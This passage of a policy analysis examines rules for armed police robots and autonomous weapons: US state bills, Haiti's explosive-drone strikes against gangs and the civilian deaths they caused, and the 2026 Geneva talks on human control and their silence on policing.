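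EFF's main reason is that police tend to find new uses for whatever they get. The California committee's analysis quotes an expert who said that police powers granted for the worst cases "tend to be used in many more situations". The record since 2016 gives this argument mixed support. Few departments have copied Dallas, although any department without its own rule was free to do so. Robots that release gas have become more familiar, often without debate by any elected body.

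But the gas cases are also the best evidence for the police, because in both Dallas in 2023 and Lubbock the robot drove out an armed man without officers having to go in after him. William Scott, San Francisco's police chief, made the broader argument for deadly force in 2022, saying that police "need the option to be able to save lives". The Policing Project, which published the Axon board's report, points out that supporters of armed robots also have a reason to want rules, because if an unregulated use goes badly wrong, police could lose their unarmed robots in the backlash, including those they use for search and rescue.

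The number of lives a total ban would lose depends on how often a gas-carrying robot succeeds where a launcher or waiting would have failed. Nobody has counted these cases, and news reports are a poor substitute because police have good reason to publicise the standoffs that end well. Quarterly reports like those in H.5444 could provide some evidence, but only if police were allowed to use the gas.

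One compromise, which none of the North Dakota bills proposed, is to allow gas in standoffs but ban it against crowds. EFF would object that a department that owns the equipment for one purpose will be tempted to use it for the other. That is a fair worry, but H.5444 includes a criminal penalty and a right to sue, which would deter such misuse better than a departmental policy does.

### Banned weapons and human control

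Neither bill has a rule on how a person must control an armed robot. Both define robots to include those steered by an officer and those that react to their own sensors. This is an advantage for prohibited uses, because a department could not escape the ban by claiming that its robot was, or was not, autonomous.

H.5444 would not require human control over the uses of robots it leaves legal. Police could send a robot to blow open a door during a hostage crisis without a person choosing the door or setting off the charge. The bill's definition refers to the machine's "operator or supervisor", but the bill gives that person no duties. North Dakota's 2025 law permits far more force but requires a person to control the weapon remotely.

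AB 2681 distinguished autonomous from nonautonomous robots only in its exemption for robot competitions. The bill required robots built to fight other robots in an arena to be "nonautonomous", but it set no such requirement for police robots carrying explosives.

Massachusetts could still add such a requirement without another vote. H.5444 requires the secretary of public safety to write regulations on the permitted police uses, and those regulations could specify who must approve a charge and who must set it off.

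## Haiti, 2025–2026: explosive drones against gangs

The American debates were mostly about a power that police had hardly used. Haiti's government has used explosive drones against gangs since March 2025, and the strikes killed at least 1,243 people in the first eleven months. As in Dallas, people steered the machines and decided whom to attack. The government has not published its rules for the strikes, if it has any, and the UN's human rights chief thinks most of them were probably illegal.

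### The task force and its contractor

Gangs control about 90 percent of the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to a July 2025 UN estimate cited in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). On 1 March 2025 the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, announced on X that a new task force was operating in the stronghold of Jimmy Chérizier, a gang leader known as Barbecue. The prime minister's office had set up the task force with the council that then governed the country, according to Amnesty International's statement *Haití* (2026).

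Weeks later the press reported that the government had hired Vectus Global, a private military company. Its founder, Erik Prince, also founded Blackwater, whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007. The US ambassador has confirmed that the contract covers quadcopter drones and "experienced fighters", and the State Department licensed the company to do the work, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*.

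The task force operates outside the oversight of the Haitian National Police, AP reports. Latin Times' *Trump Administration Weighs Drone Strikes on Mexican Cartels* reports that it has 129 members and works under Vectus's supervision. Vectus has sent about 200 people from the United States, Europe and El Salvador, who train Haitian forces and coordinate strikes, according to Militarnyi's *American Vectus Global PMC Replaces Haiti’s Army and Police*. The UN human rights office found that Haitian forces and Vectus carried out some operations together and that Vectus carried out others alone. In the operations Vectus carried out alone, a foreign company's employees killed people on the state's behalf.

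Vectus also has a commercial reason to present the strikes as a success, whether or not they are. *Haiti's Vectus Gamble*, by Ackerson, reports that Prince has said the company will design and set up a customs programme once the country is more secure.

Canada's federal police and the Kenya-led international mission distanced themselves from the drones because of civilian casualties, according to canada-haiti.ca, an advocacy site that opposes the strikes. The UN-backed Gang Suppression Force, which has since replaced the Kenya-led mission, has a hotline for complaints about its conduct, and UN staff review operations with its commanders. Nobody has announced similar arrangements for the task force.

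### How a strike works

The weapon is a quadcopter with explosives attached, and it is destroyed when they detonate. SOFX's *Haiti Uses Kamikaze Drones Against Gangs as Violence Escalates* (2025) describes a task force video of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching a live picture from the drone's nose. The drones can fly between buildings and moving vehicles while their controllers track a suspect on screen, according to The Star's *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026). Nobody has reported that any of them choose their own targets.

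The drones don't always explode where or when the pilot intends. In August 2025 residents of Kenscoff, in the hills above the capital, found one that the task force had launched. It blew up, killing two police officers and injuring six others, according to Counter-IED Report's *Haiti’s Beleaguered Government Launches Drones Against Gangs*. An unexploded drone in a gang-held neighbourhood may lie there until somebody picks it up. On 11 March 2026 a drone fell into the yard of a home in the Martissant neighbourhood and seriously injured two girls, aged seven and nine, one of whom lost a foot.

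### Counting the dead

Human Rights Watch published the fullest count of casualties on 10 March 2026. It found that 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026 killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. One operation killed 57 people, according to Daily Pioneer's *Human Rights Watch details deaths by drone attacks in Haiti*.

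Human Rights Watch (2026) compiled these totals from several sources and examined only a few strikes in detail. Its researchers analysed seven videos, matched four of them to places in the capital, and spoke to witnesses and doctors. They also marked the site of one strike on a satellite image. The totals are therefore only as reliable as the underlying records, and the claim that some strikes were deliberate unlawful killings is based on the few examined in detail.

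The pace of drone operations rose sharply from November 2025. News Americas Now's *Is Haiti Becoming The Caribbean’s First Drone War Zone?* (2026) gives 29 operations for August to October 2025 and 57 from November to 21 January 2026, which leaves 55 for the first five months of the campaign. More than 40 percent of the deaths came after 1 December.

The least certain part of the count is who belonged to a gang. If the figures are right, fewer than 5 percent of the dead were children or adults outside the gangs. But no court has examined the other deaths, and a man who dies beside a gang leader could easily be recorded as a gang member. The UN human rights office also counted 60 residents killed and 49 injured over nearly the same period, but its 60 are 47 adults and 13 children, and include people hit by gunfire from helicopters. The matching totals suggest that the two organisations used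 some of the same records, so each only weakly confirms the other.

The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) from BINUH, the UN's political office in Haiti, lists 1,149 people killed and 454 injured in all security force operations from January to March 2026. Ground operations accounted for 626 of the deaths and 304 of the injuries. The report gives no total for drones, but subtracting the ground figures leaves 523 killed and 150 injured. This method is probably sound, because the same subtraction for ordinary residents exactly matches BINUH's published drone figures of 41 killed and 28 injured.

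These deaths can't all be added to Human Rights Watch's count, because the two periods overlap by three weeks. Small Wars Journal says drones killed more than 250 people at the start of 2026. If those deaths fell within the overlap, drones had killed around 1,500 people by the end of March, and the killing had slowed after January.

For the following six months, the UN's summaries appear to give drone casualties only for people who were not gang members. The figures below come from BINUH's *Gang violence in Haiti continues to spread beyond the capital*, the quarterly report, BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) and UN News' *Haiti* (2026).

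| Period | Killed in all the violence | Share of casualties from security operations | Residents killed or injured by explosive drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,251 | 61% | at least 39 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,642 | 69% | 69 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,408 | more than 40% | 9 |
| July–September 2026 | 1,167 | more than half | 14 |

The fall after March could be due to fewer strikes, more careful pilots or gangs moving elsewhere, but it is impossible to tell without the number of strikes. The 69 are all the people outside the gangs whom drones killed or injured in those three months. Small Wars Journal misreads the figure as the death toll from a single attack on a gang leader's home.

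### The birthday party in Simon Pelé

On 20 September 2025 Steevenson Albert, a gang leader known as Djouma, was celebrating his birthday in Simon Pelé, a poor neighbourhood of the capital. His gang was handing out gifts, and children had come. Two drones attacked, according to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), for which the Haitian human-rights network RNDDH interviewed survivors, relatives and residents.

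Human Rights Watch found that the explosion killed ten people who were not in the gang, nine of them children between 3 and 12. Amnesty International counts at least 16 dead, including eight children. One woman lost her husband and their three-year-old daughter, who was with him where he made his crafts. Another lost her six-year-old, who was playing nearby.

An attack on a birthday party is hard to explain as a response to sudden danger. Somebody presumably knew about the party in advance and chose it because Djouma would be there. The pilots may have missed the children on their screens, seen them and gone ahead, or lost control of a drone.

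Many strikes have had much less publicity. A shopkeeper in Martissant told Human Rights Watch that she was on the phone to her cousin when a drone hit the cousin's truck. She had seen no sign of a threat and did not know why anyone would attack the truck. She found her cousin dead but could not recover the body, because she would have had to pay the gangs for it.

### The case for the strikes

Haiti's leaders regard the gangs as terrorists because of their violence against residents. Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland reported for Reuters in March 2026 that one in four Haitians lives in an area under gang control. That month the Gran Grif gang sent more than a hundred men with rifles and radios to attack 16 localities north of the capital. They killed 95 residents, dragging some from their beds. In July and August gangs killed at least 105 people in Kenscoff, including 19 children. Ordinary policing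 had not stopped the gangs, and the government would also have been responsible for deaths if it had left such neighbourhoods to them.

Supporters say the drones have frightened the gangs. An anonymous security operative told the Miami Herald, according to Latin Times, that probably half the gangs were "just abandoning their positions completely". The operative is on the government's side, but BINUH's reports support part of the claim. In early 2026 gangs withdrew from several neighbourhoods of the capital, including Bel Air and Solino, and their killings there fell sharply. A maternity ward, some schools and a large street market reopened.

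According to UN figures for the first quarter of 2026, residents outside the gangs made up about 34 percent of the people killed or injured in ground operations, compared with about 10 percent for drones. Police also took few casualties, with one officer killed and nine injured in three months of operations. If the alternative to a drone strike is a gun battle in a crowded neighbourhood, the drone may well kill fewer bystanders.

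The comparison has two weaknesses. It depends on the same uncertain labels, and after a drone strike fewer of the attackers can say whom it hit. It also assumes that the police would otherwise have fought a gun battle, but a planned attack on a man who is not fighting anyone does not replace one.

The gains have also been fragile. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, wrote in March 2026 that drones had forced gang leaders to keep moving and limited daytime attacks, but had not killed or led to the arrest of any major leader. Some leaders had dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians. By the autumn, gang members were regaining a foothold in Bel Air. UN News' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) describes gangs seeking new territory and revenue under pressure. Because ground and air operations went on together,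 the early gains and later losses don't show what the drones achieved alone.

A Haitian official, speaking anonymously, called the civilian deaths "inevitable" in gang areas and said that to him they were "just a detail", according to canada-haiti.ca. The government, the police and Vectus did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions.

### Police rules or the rules of war

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in autumn 2025 that most of the strikes were "likely unlawful under international human rights law", the Miami Herald reported. His spokeswoman, Marta Hurtado, later explained that some or even most of them could be described as targeted killings, because the attackers appeared to have identified particular people beforehand and set out to kill them, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*.

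Türk, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch all assume that law-enforcement rules apply, under which police may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Amnesty argues that the gangs, however violent, are a problem of crime and public order. BINUH applies human-rights law to anyone who uses force for the Haitian state, so the government cannot avoid that law by hiring a company.

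The other view is that parts of Haiti are at war. Small Wars Journal accepts that the law of armed conflict may apply where the violence is intense enough and the gangs are organised enough. Some facts support this view. Gran Grif's attack in March took planning and command, several gangs hold territory, and the state has killed more than a thousand people with explosives. But much of the violence is extortion, kidnapping and fighting between gangs. A lawyer could reasonably argue that Haiti is in an armed conflict with one or two of the gangs, but it would be harder to argue this for all 26.

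If a drone attacked gunmen who were shooting residents in their homes, both bodies of law would probably allow the strike, provided the pilot had no less harmful way to stop them and kept clear of bystanders. The choice of law matters most when the target is not fighting at the time, such as a gang commander driving alone down an empty street. Killing him would be illegal under law-enforcement rules but could be lawful in an armed conflict.

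Such strikes may be common. In several of the videos Human Rights Watch reviewed, the people under attack did not appear to be doing anything violent.

The Simon Pelé strike would be hard to defend under either body of law. Law-enforcement rules forbid killing a man at his own party, whether or not children are present. The law of armed conflict would require the attackers to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military value of killing one neighbourhood's gang leader, and to take precautions to spare civilians. If they could see small children queueing for presents, they should have called off the strike.

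The law judges each attack separately, so the low average share of bystanders among the dead would not justify any particular attack. Most of the statistics rely on the label "gang member", which does not determine whether a killing was lawful. Gangs use children as messengers and lookouts, often by force. Police may not kill someone merely for being a lookout. Even in an armed conflict, soldiers may generally attack only people who fight for an armed group or take a direct part in the fighting.

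### Who approves a strike, and who investigates

The public does not know who approves a strike, and the government has not disclosed the task force's mandate or composition. In May 2026, Amnesty International asked it to publish the legal basis for the strikes, the criteria for choosing targets, the chain of command and detailed casualty figures. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International also asks who operates the drones. By contrast, San Francisco's short-lived policy allowing lethal robots named three officers who could approve their use.

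Little is known about how the attackers identify people. They can follow somebody on live video, but the video does not show his name or what he has done. That information must come from informants, surveillance or the contractor's own analysis, and a mistake in it would lead a pilot to kill the wrong person, however accurate the strike.

BINUH said in its report on early 2026 that it had received no information that the authorities were investigating any death or injury from the security operations, including those of children. The police inspectorate does investigate alleged summary executions by officers. BINUH sent it 125 such cases in 2025, and investigators had finished 17 by the following spring. The task force is not part of the police, so the inspectorate may well have no authority over its strikes. The only drone case that BINUH describes in the Haitian courts concerns gangs allegedly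 buying drones in the Dominican Republic, and prosecutors have released 23 of the 36 suspects.

There is no public sign of compensation for bereaved families either. They might sue in the United States, where Prince's company is based. A 1991 American law lets relatives sue a person who carried out an extrajudicial killing under a foreign government's authority, but the Supreme Court has held that it does not allow suits against companies. Families would have to name the individual responsible, and neither the government nor Vectus has disclosed who that is.

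The American government has more influence, because it licensed Vectus and can attach conditions or withdraw the licence. It seems to be moving closer to the company instead. Common Dreams reports that the Pentagon plans to "formalize" coordination among the Gang Suppression Force, the task force and Vectus, and that Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman, has questioned officials about it at a hearing.

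### People at the controls

The available evidence suggests that requiring a person to decide on each use of force would have changed nothing in Haiti, because people already chose the targets and steered the drones into them. Hurtado objected that the killings were too deliberate. Human control in this narrow sense makes it possible to blame a person for a death, but it does not limit whom that person may kill.

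Advocates of stricter definitions could answer that this was never real control, because people control a weapon only if they understand the situation, can stop the attack and will have to account for it afterwards. The Haitian pilots could watch the target until the last moment and presumably steer away. But they had little reason to fear an investigation, and Simon Pelé raises the question of whether they understood what was on the screen. If control includes accountability, the Haitian strikes probably don't qualify, even with a person flying every drone. A definition that requires only a person at the controls would include them, along with almost any other killing by remote control.

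An autonomous drone could still make matters worse. A machine that only looks for a particular face or truck might strike even when children are present, whereas a pilot who sees them can turn away. Automation would also remove the one person an investigator could ask what he saw. But Haiti's most serious problems, the secret criteria and the lack of any investigation, would remain with or without a pilot.

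The pilots' video could settle some of the disputed facts, such as whether the children in Simon Pelé were visible before the drones exploded. The task force has released footage of its drones for publicity, so it evidently keeps some recordings. Haiti could have an oversight committee review every recording, as Axon promised for its Taser drone, and still carry out any strike it can justify.

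## Autonomous weapons talks and their silence on policing

A rule that only required a person at the controls would have permitted the Haitian strikes. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade on a fuller idea of human control, and in September 2026 they agreed on wording for it. They wrote it for war, under a convention that does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances. A treaty made under that convention may therefore not cover police use of autonomous weapons.

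### From "judgment" to "control"

The US Defense Department wrote one of the first national policies on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is nearly the same as the one Christof Heyns gave the UN in 2013.

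The Pentagon's policy does not ban autonomous weapons or specify how much human judgment is enough. The crew of a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has little time for judgment, but an attack on people would call for more judgment. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The policy binds only the Defense Department, so city police and ICE do not have to follow it.

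In 2013 Article 36, a British advocacy group, proposed a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human control". It wanted people to control each individual attack, and argued that someone who approves whatever a computer suggests, without the time or information to question it, is not in control. The phrase spread after governments first discussed the subject in Geneva in 2014, partly because it was vague enough for states that disagreed about particular weapons to use. American officials preferred "judgment". In their view, a commander can exercise judgment by choosing a reliable weapon for the task, and steering it by hand afterwards may only make it less accurate.

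The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, concentrated on what the weapons target. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that attack people or have effects nobody can predict, and limiting the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats the proposal in treaty language. The proposed text would ban weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase close to the legal definition of an anti-personnel landmine. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

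The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, mainly because a machine might not recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It also argues that if armies develop these weapons, police may acquire them, and that their use in law enforcement would probably violate human-rights law. Few other participants in the Geneva talks cite policing as a reason to ban a military weapon.

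### The Geneva compromise

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) began in 2014 and became a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The December 2025 version of the group's running draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American vocabulary with the campaigners'.

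Under the draft, that meant a person would assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command. Those in charge would limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The system could not significantly change its own mission, and people would have to be able to deactivate it in time, unless it could destroy or disable itself.

Governments disagreed about when a person has to exercise this control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked them in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether earlier control can be enough. The final text did not end the disagreement. Shortly before its adoption, Turkey's delegate said that the wording does not require constant direct control and sets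 no standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told a later meeting that states should choose the forms of control for themselves.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Three days earlier, Bonnie Docherty had urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). They seem not to have done so, since In den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment" when presenting the result the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The difference may be small, because the surrounding measures still give people duties. But a government could argue that software may supply the control if a person has made a judgment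 beforehand. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

### Which weapons the text would cover

The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as any system that can find, choose and fatally attack a target while nobody is operating it. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, analyses this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It excludes remotely operated robots, so the agreed rules would not have applied to the Dallas bomb or the Haitian drones even in wartime.

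Less-lethal weapons are a harder case. An example would be a drone that picked out people in a crowd by itself and fired a Taser at them. In den Bosch told delegations that "is capable of" governs the whole definition and that the purpose of a system's design doesn't matter. On that reading the drone would count, because Tasers sometimes kill. A government could reply that an occasional death does not make a weapon lethal. The definition would then depend on the same doubtful line between lethal and less-lethal weapons that troubled legislators in North Dakota.

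Whether a weapon meets the definition also depends on who picks the target. In den Bosch distinguished between cases where the attackers have identified a particular group of targets and cases where the machine makes its own choices within a category. Only the second kind clearly meets the definition. A drone that an officer locks on to one man, and that then finishes the flight alone, might therefore fall outside it, while a drone sent to find anyone holding a rifle would be covered.

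Sari is concerned that the definition is too broad. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", but the final one only requires them to operate together. He argues that in a network of sensors and weapons, equipment might count as part of the weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. Axon's founder once imagined gunshot-detecting software that releases an armed drone in a daycare centre. If the drone chose its own target, the sensors that detected the shots might also count as part of the weapon and need the same legal review.

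### A convention for armed conflict

The CCW originally covered mainly wars between states. In 2001 its members extended it to civil wars, but the same amendment excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence". Such events are not armed conflicts, and governments were presumably reluctant to let a weapons treaty regulate how they deal with unrest at home. The exclusion covers all the American standoffs.

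If a state in Haiti's position had joined a new CCW protocol and was in an armed conflict with one gang, the protocol would cover autonomous attacks on that gang but not on a less organised gang nearby. The treaty would therefore restrict the government's choice of weapon less when the violence fell short of armed conflict, although law-enforcement rules would forbid more of the killing.

The drafts have the same limit. The December 2025 definition began with a phrase confining it to the CCW's scope, in brackets because it was still in dispute. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep a reference to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict) because it left room for human-rights law. In den Bosch later described the human-control requirement as a means of complying with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human-rights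 law applies during armed conflict, so an advocate could still invoke it there, but this wording gives no basis for applying the requirement to an ordinary police operation.

Negotiators could include policing in a protocol on autonomous weapons, because the 2001 amendment lets later protocols set their own scope. But the protocol would need the agreement of governments that have resisted any new rules.

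Leaving police out of a weapons treaty would not make autonomous police weapons legal, because human-rights law and the UN *Basic Principles* on police force would still apply. But courts usually apply these general standards after somebody has been hurt, whereas a treaty can stop a government from acquiring the weapon. A company that could no longer sell a machine to armies would also have good reason to offer it to police.

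### The November 2026 decision

Support for a treaty was broad before the CCW's review conference met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including a majority of the CCW's members, and 130 that wanted some kind of legally binding instrument. A philanthropic group quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations. The American and Russian governments say existing law is sufficient.

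Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The conference agreed to begin developing rules and kept the 2028 target, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Jurist's headline was *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

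The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block the text the experts produce. Holding the talks there also keeps them within a framework made for armed conflict, which makes it less likely that anyone will raise policing.

### The General Assembly's wider remit

The UN General Assembly's remit extends beyond armed conflict. In Resolution 78/241, adopted in December 2023, it affirmed that both human-rights law and humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons. It also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on several subjects, including "the role of humans in the use of force", according to the United States' reply, which quoted the request. That phrase covers a police officer's decision to shoot as well as a soldier's, but the request does not mention police.

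A further resolution in 2024 led to consultations in New York in May 2025, where Docherty argued that autonomous weapons would end up in law enforcement. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for another resolution in the Assembly on 29 October 2026. These votes have some political weight but do not bind governments. A reference to human-rights law only confirms that existing rules apply, and does not specify how much human control a police force needs.

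### Heyns and the suspect's claim to a human decision

In a 2016 *Human Rights Quarterly* article on autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, Heyns made the fullest case that policing is a harder setting for them than war. He reasoned that police must protect the public, including the suspect, and so must decide whether force against this particular person is unavoidable now. He thought this judgment required more personal involvement than most decisions in battle.

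He also appealed to dignity, arguing that a machine, however accurate, treats the person it kills as an object to process, because no human has considered whether the death is necessary. He concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement.

He accepted automation that keeps people in control. Such a machine, he wrote, can help people act on their own judgment, and because it gives them more control, the law should hold them to a higher standard. This applies well to remotely operated robots, because an operator with a steady camera and an hour to think has less excuse for a mistake than an officer who meets a gunman in a doorway.

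One argument against a ban is that frightened officers shoot people who are holding phones, and machines do not panic. If software became much better than officers at recognising a gun, more people would die under a ban. That is a good reason to have software warn an officer before he fires, but a weaker reason to let the software fire, because recognising a gun is only part of the decision. The man holding it may be about to put it down, and an officer who is talking to him can affect whether he does.

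### The UN's 2020 guidance

The UN human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) explains how police may use each type of less-lethal weapon. It treats these weapons as less likely than firearms to kill or seriously injure people, but not as harmless. Under the guidance, officers should generally fire rubber bullets only at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent person, to stop an imminent threat of injury. Shooting from above makes them more likely to hit somebody in the head. Police should not use chemical irritants in a closed space with poor ventilation or no way out.

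These standards don't bind governments, but they are more useful to a police department than anything in the Geneva text. A drone that fires rubber bullets would have trouble complying because it normally shoots from above. A bomb robot that releases tear gas into a room could comply if the suspect has a way out, as the men in the Dallas culvert and the Lubbock hotel did. The standards apply whether an officer, a pilot or a program releases the weapon.

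The same year, a separate UN body, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, issued a general comment on peaceful assembly. Under the comment, drafted under Heyns's lead, governments should never police an assembly with fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. The comment is not binding, but it carries weight with courts. The rule on autonomous weapons covers only lethal force at assemblies, so it would not settle whether police could send an autonomous robot after a barricaded gunman or let a drone pepper-spray protesters on its own.

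### Human Rights Watch's 2025 report

In April 2025 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which applies human rights law to autonomous weapons in both war and policing. It argues that these weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, and the principles of human dignity and non-discrimination. It calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people.

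On the right to life, the report argues that deciding whether force is a last resort requires reading subtle behaviour, talking to the person and adapting to the unexpected, and that a machine does none of these as a human would. At protests, a machine might not distinguish violent people from peaceful ones, and fear of it could keep everyone at home. After a wrongful killing, victims might be unable to establish who was responsible. The report also objects on privacy grounds, because training such weapons and finding their targets both require surveillance.

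Arguments that rest on what machines cannot perceive need constant checking, because AI systems have improved quickly at interpreting images and speech. The argument about remedies does not depend on technical limits. But the Haitian strikes weaken it as an objection to autonomy in particular, because people flew those drones and bereaved families still cannot find out who ordered an attack.

### The case for studying police robots

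Negotiators who want to write a workable rule on human control have little public material from war, because armies keep their targeting procedures secret. They have much more public material from police use of robots.

San Francisco's supervisors rewrote their rule on lethal robots in public, so anyone can compare the versions and the votes. Oakland's order specifies who may approve a deployment and who checks that the rounds are blanks. North Dakota's 2025 rule, which is short and in force, requires a person to remotely control any less-lethal weapon and does not need a word like "appropriate". A delegate could object that it is too strict for missile defence, but would have to explain exactly where it fails.

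Court review is another advantage in principle. After a police killing, a judge may examine the whole encounter, including what the officer knew about the person killed, with lawyers on both sides. Few attacks in war are reviewed this way.

The standoffs also help with the question of when human judgment must take place, which divided the Geneva experts. In Dallas people made every decision, but nobody had to confirm at the last moment that the suspect still threatened a life. The chief's order alone would satisfy a rule requiring "human judgment" unless its drafters specified when that judgment must occur. Police cases make this easy to see because they involve a single suspect and a known sequence of events.

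### The objections

There are few cases to learn from. No judge ruled on the two gravest American ones, the explosions in Dallas and Maine, so there is less evidence from courts than the argument for relying on it implies.

Hardly any of the police robots were autonomous. A remotely operated robot cannot misidentify a target by itself, attack faster than its supervisor can react, or behave unpredictably when it meets something absent from its training data. These are the main dangers that the Geneva talks address, and police robots provide almost no evidence about them. The police cases do show problems that exist even with a person at the controls, such as a poor view of the scene or a vague order, but they cannot show how much worse or better autonomy would be.

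The evidence is also mostly American. The United States has unusually many armed suspects, thousands of independent police departments and a tradition of suing officers. A country with a national police force might have to settle in one regulation what American cities debate separately. The best-documented places have used robotic force very little. Haiti, the large exception to the American focus, has used it most, with at least 1,243 deaths in under eleven months, but it is the worst documented and its government has published no rules.

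These objections rule out statistical conclusions, such as how often operators make mistakes. They matter less when police texts are used as drafting examples, because an exception can be badly worded even if nobody has used it.

The remaining objection is that police work under different law, so police rules would mislead negotiators concerned with war. Two older weapons provide a test of this objection, because governments have long had different rules for them in war and in policing.

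### Tear gas and expanding bullets

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments may not use tear gas "as a method of warfare", but they may use it for law enforcement, including riot control. The convention therefore allowed police in Lubbock to drive a robot into a hotel room and release gas. Soldiers who used the same robot to gas an enemy fighter out of a house would violate the convention, although they could lawfully blow up the house with him inside if they respected the limits on harm to civilians.

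Tear gas is banned in war but allowed in policing because soldiers under a cloud of gas cannot easily tell whether it is tear gas or something deadly, and they may retaliate with something worse. Armies have also used tear gas to drive people into the open and then shoot them. Police rarely face an opponent who might respond with nerve agents, and they use the gas to arrest people.

Expanding bullets follow the same pattern. In an 1899 declaration at The Hague, governments renounced "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body" in wars among themselves, because these bullets cause terrible wounds and an ordinary bullet is usually enough to put a soldier out of the fight. Many police forces issue expanding bullets because they tend to stay in the body instead of passing through and hitting a bystander, and may stop an attacker with fewer shots.

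Law-enforcement rules are stricter about whom the state may kill and when, but the law of armed conflict is stricter about these two weapons. Copying police weapons rules into a treaty on war would have produced the wrong rule for both. The objection that policing and war fall under different law is therefore a good argument against simply copying the rules.

Physical facts carry over from military to police use better than rules do. Gas in a sealed room is just as dangerous, and a bullet passes through a body in the same way, whether soldiers or police use them. An operator can also see the same things through a robot's camera, and two people need the same time to approve a request by radio.

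Negotiators can also use the comparison to decide whether police should get their own rule on autonomous weapons, by asking whether the reason for a restriction in war disappears in policing. It largely does for tear gas, but the main reasons for human control remain. Somebody still has to judge the target and answer for a mistake, and on Heyns's argument both matter more when the target is a suspect with a right to life. The best argument for an exception is speed, since seconds matter in an emergency such as a school shooting. But a machine that chose its own target in a crowded corridor could kill a fleeing student, whereas police were allowed to use expanding bullets mainly to protect bystanders.

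A loosely worded police exception can also do harm. In October 2002 armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an anaesthetic gas, far more dangerous than tear gas, and stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could point to the Chemical Weapons Convention's law-enforcement exception, which was unclear about the chemicals it covered. The convention's members did not decide until 2021 that spraying such drugs into the air fell outside the exception, and Russia opposed the decision.

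In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's decision to use the gas, given the danger to the hostages, but found that Russia had violated their right to life by planning the rescue and the medical care badly. It also faulted the investigation. An inquiry into an autonomous police weapon would likewise have to examine the preparations and the aftermath as well as the decision to use the weapon.
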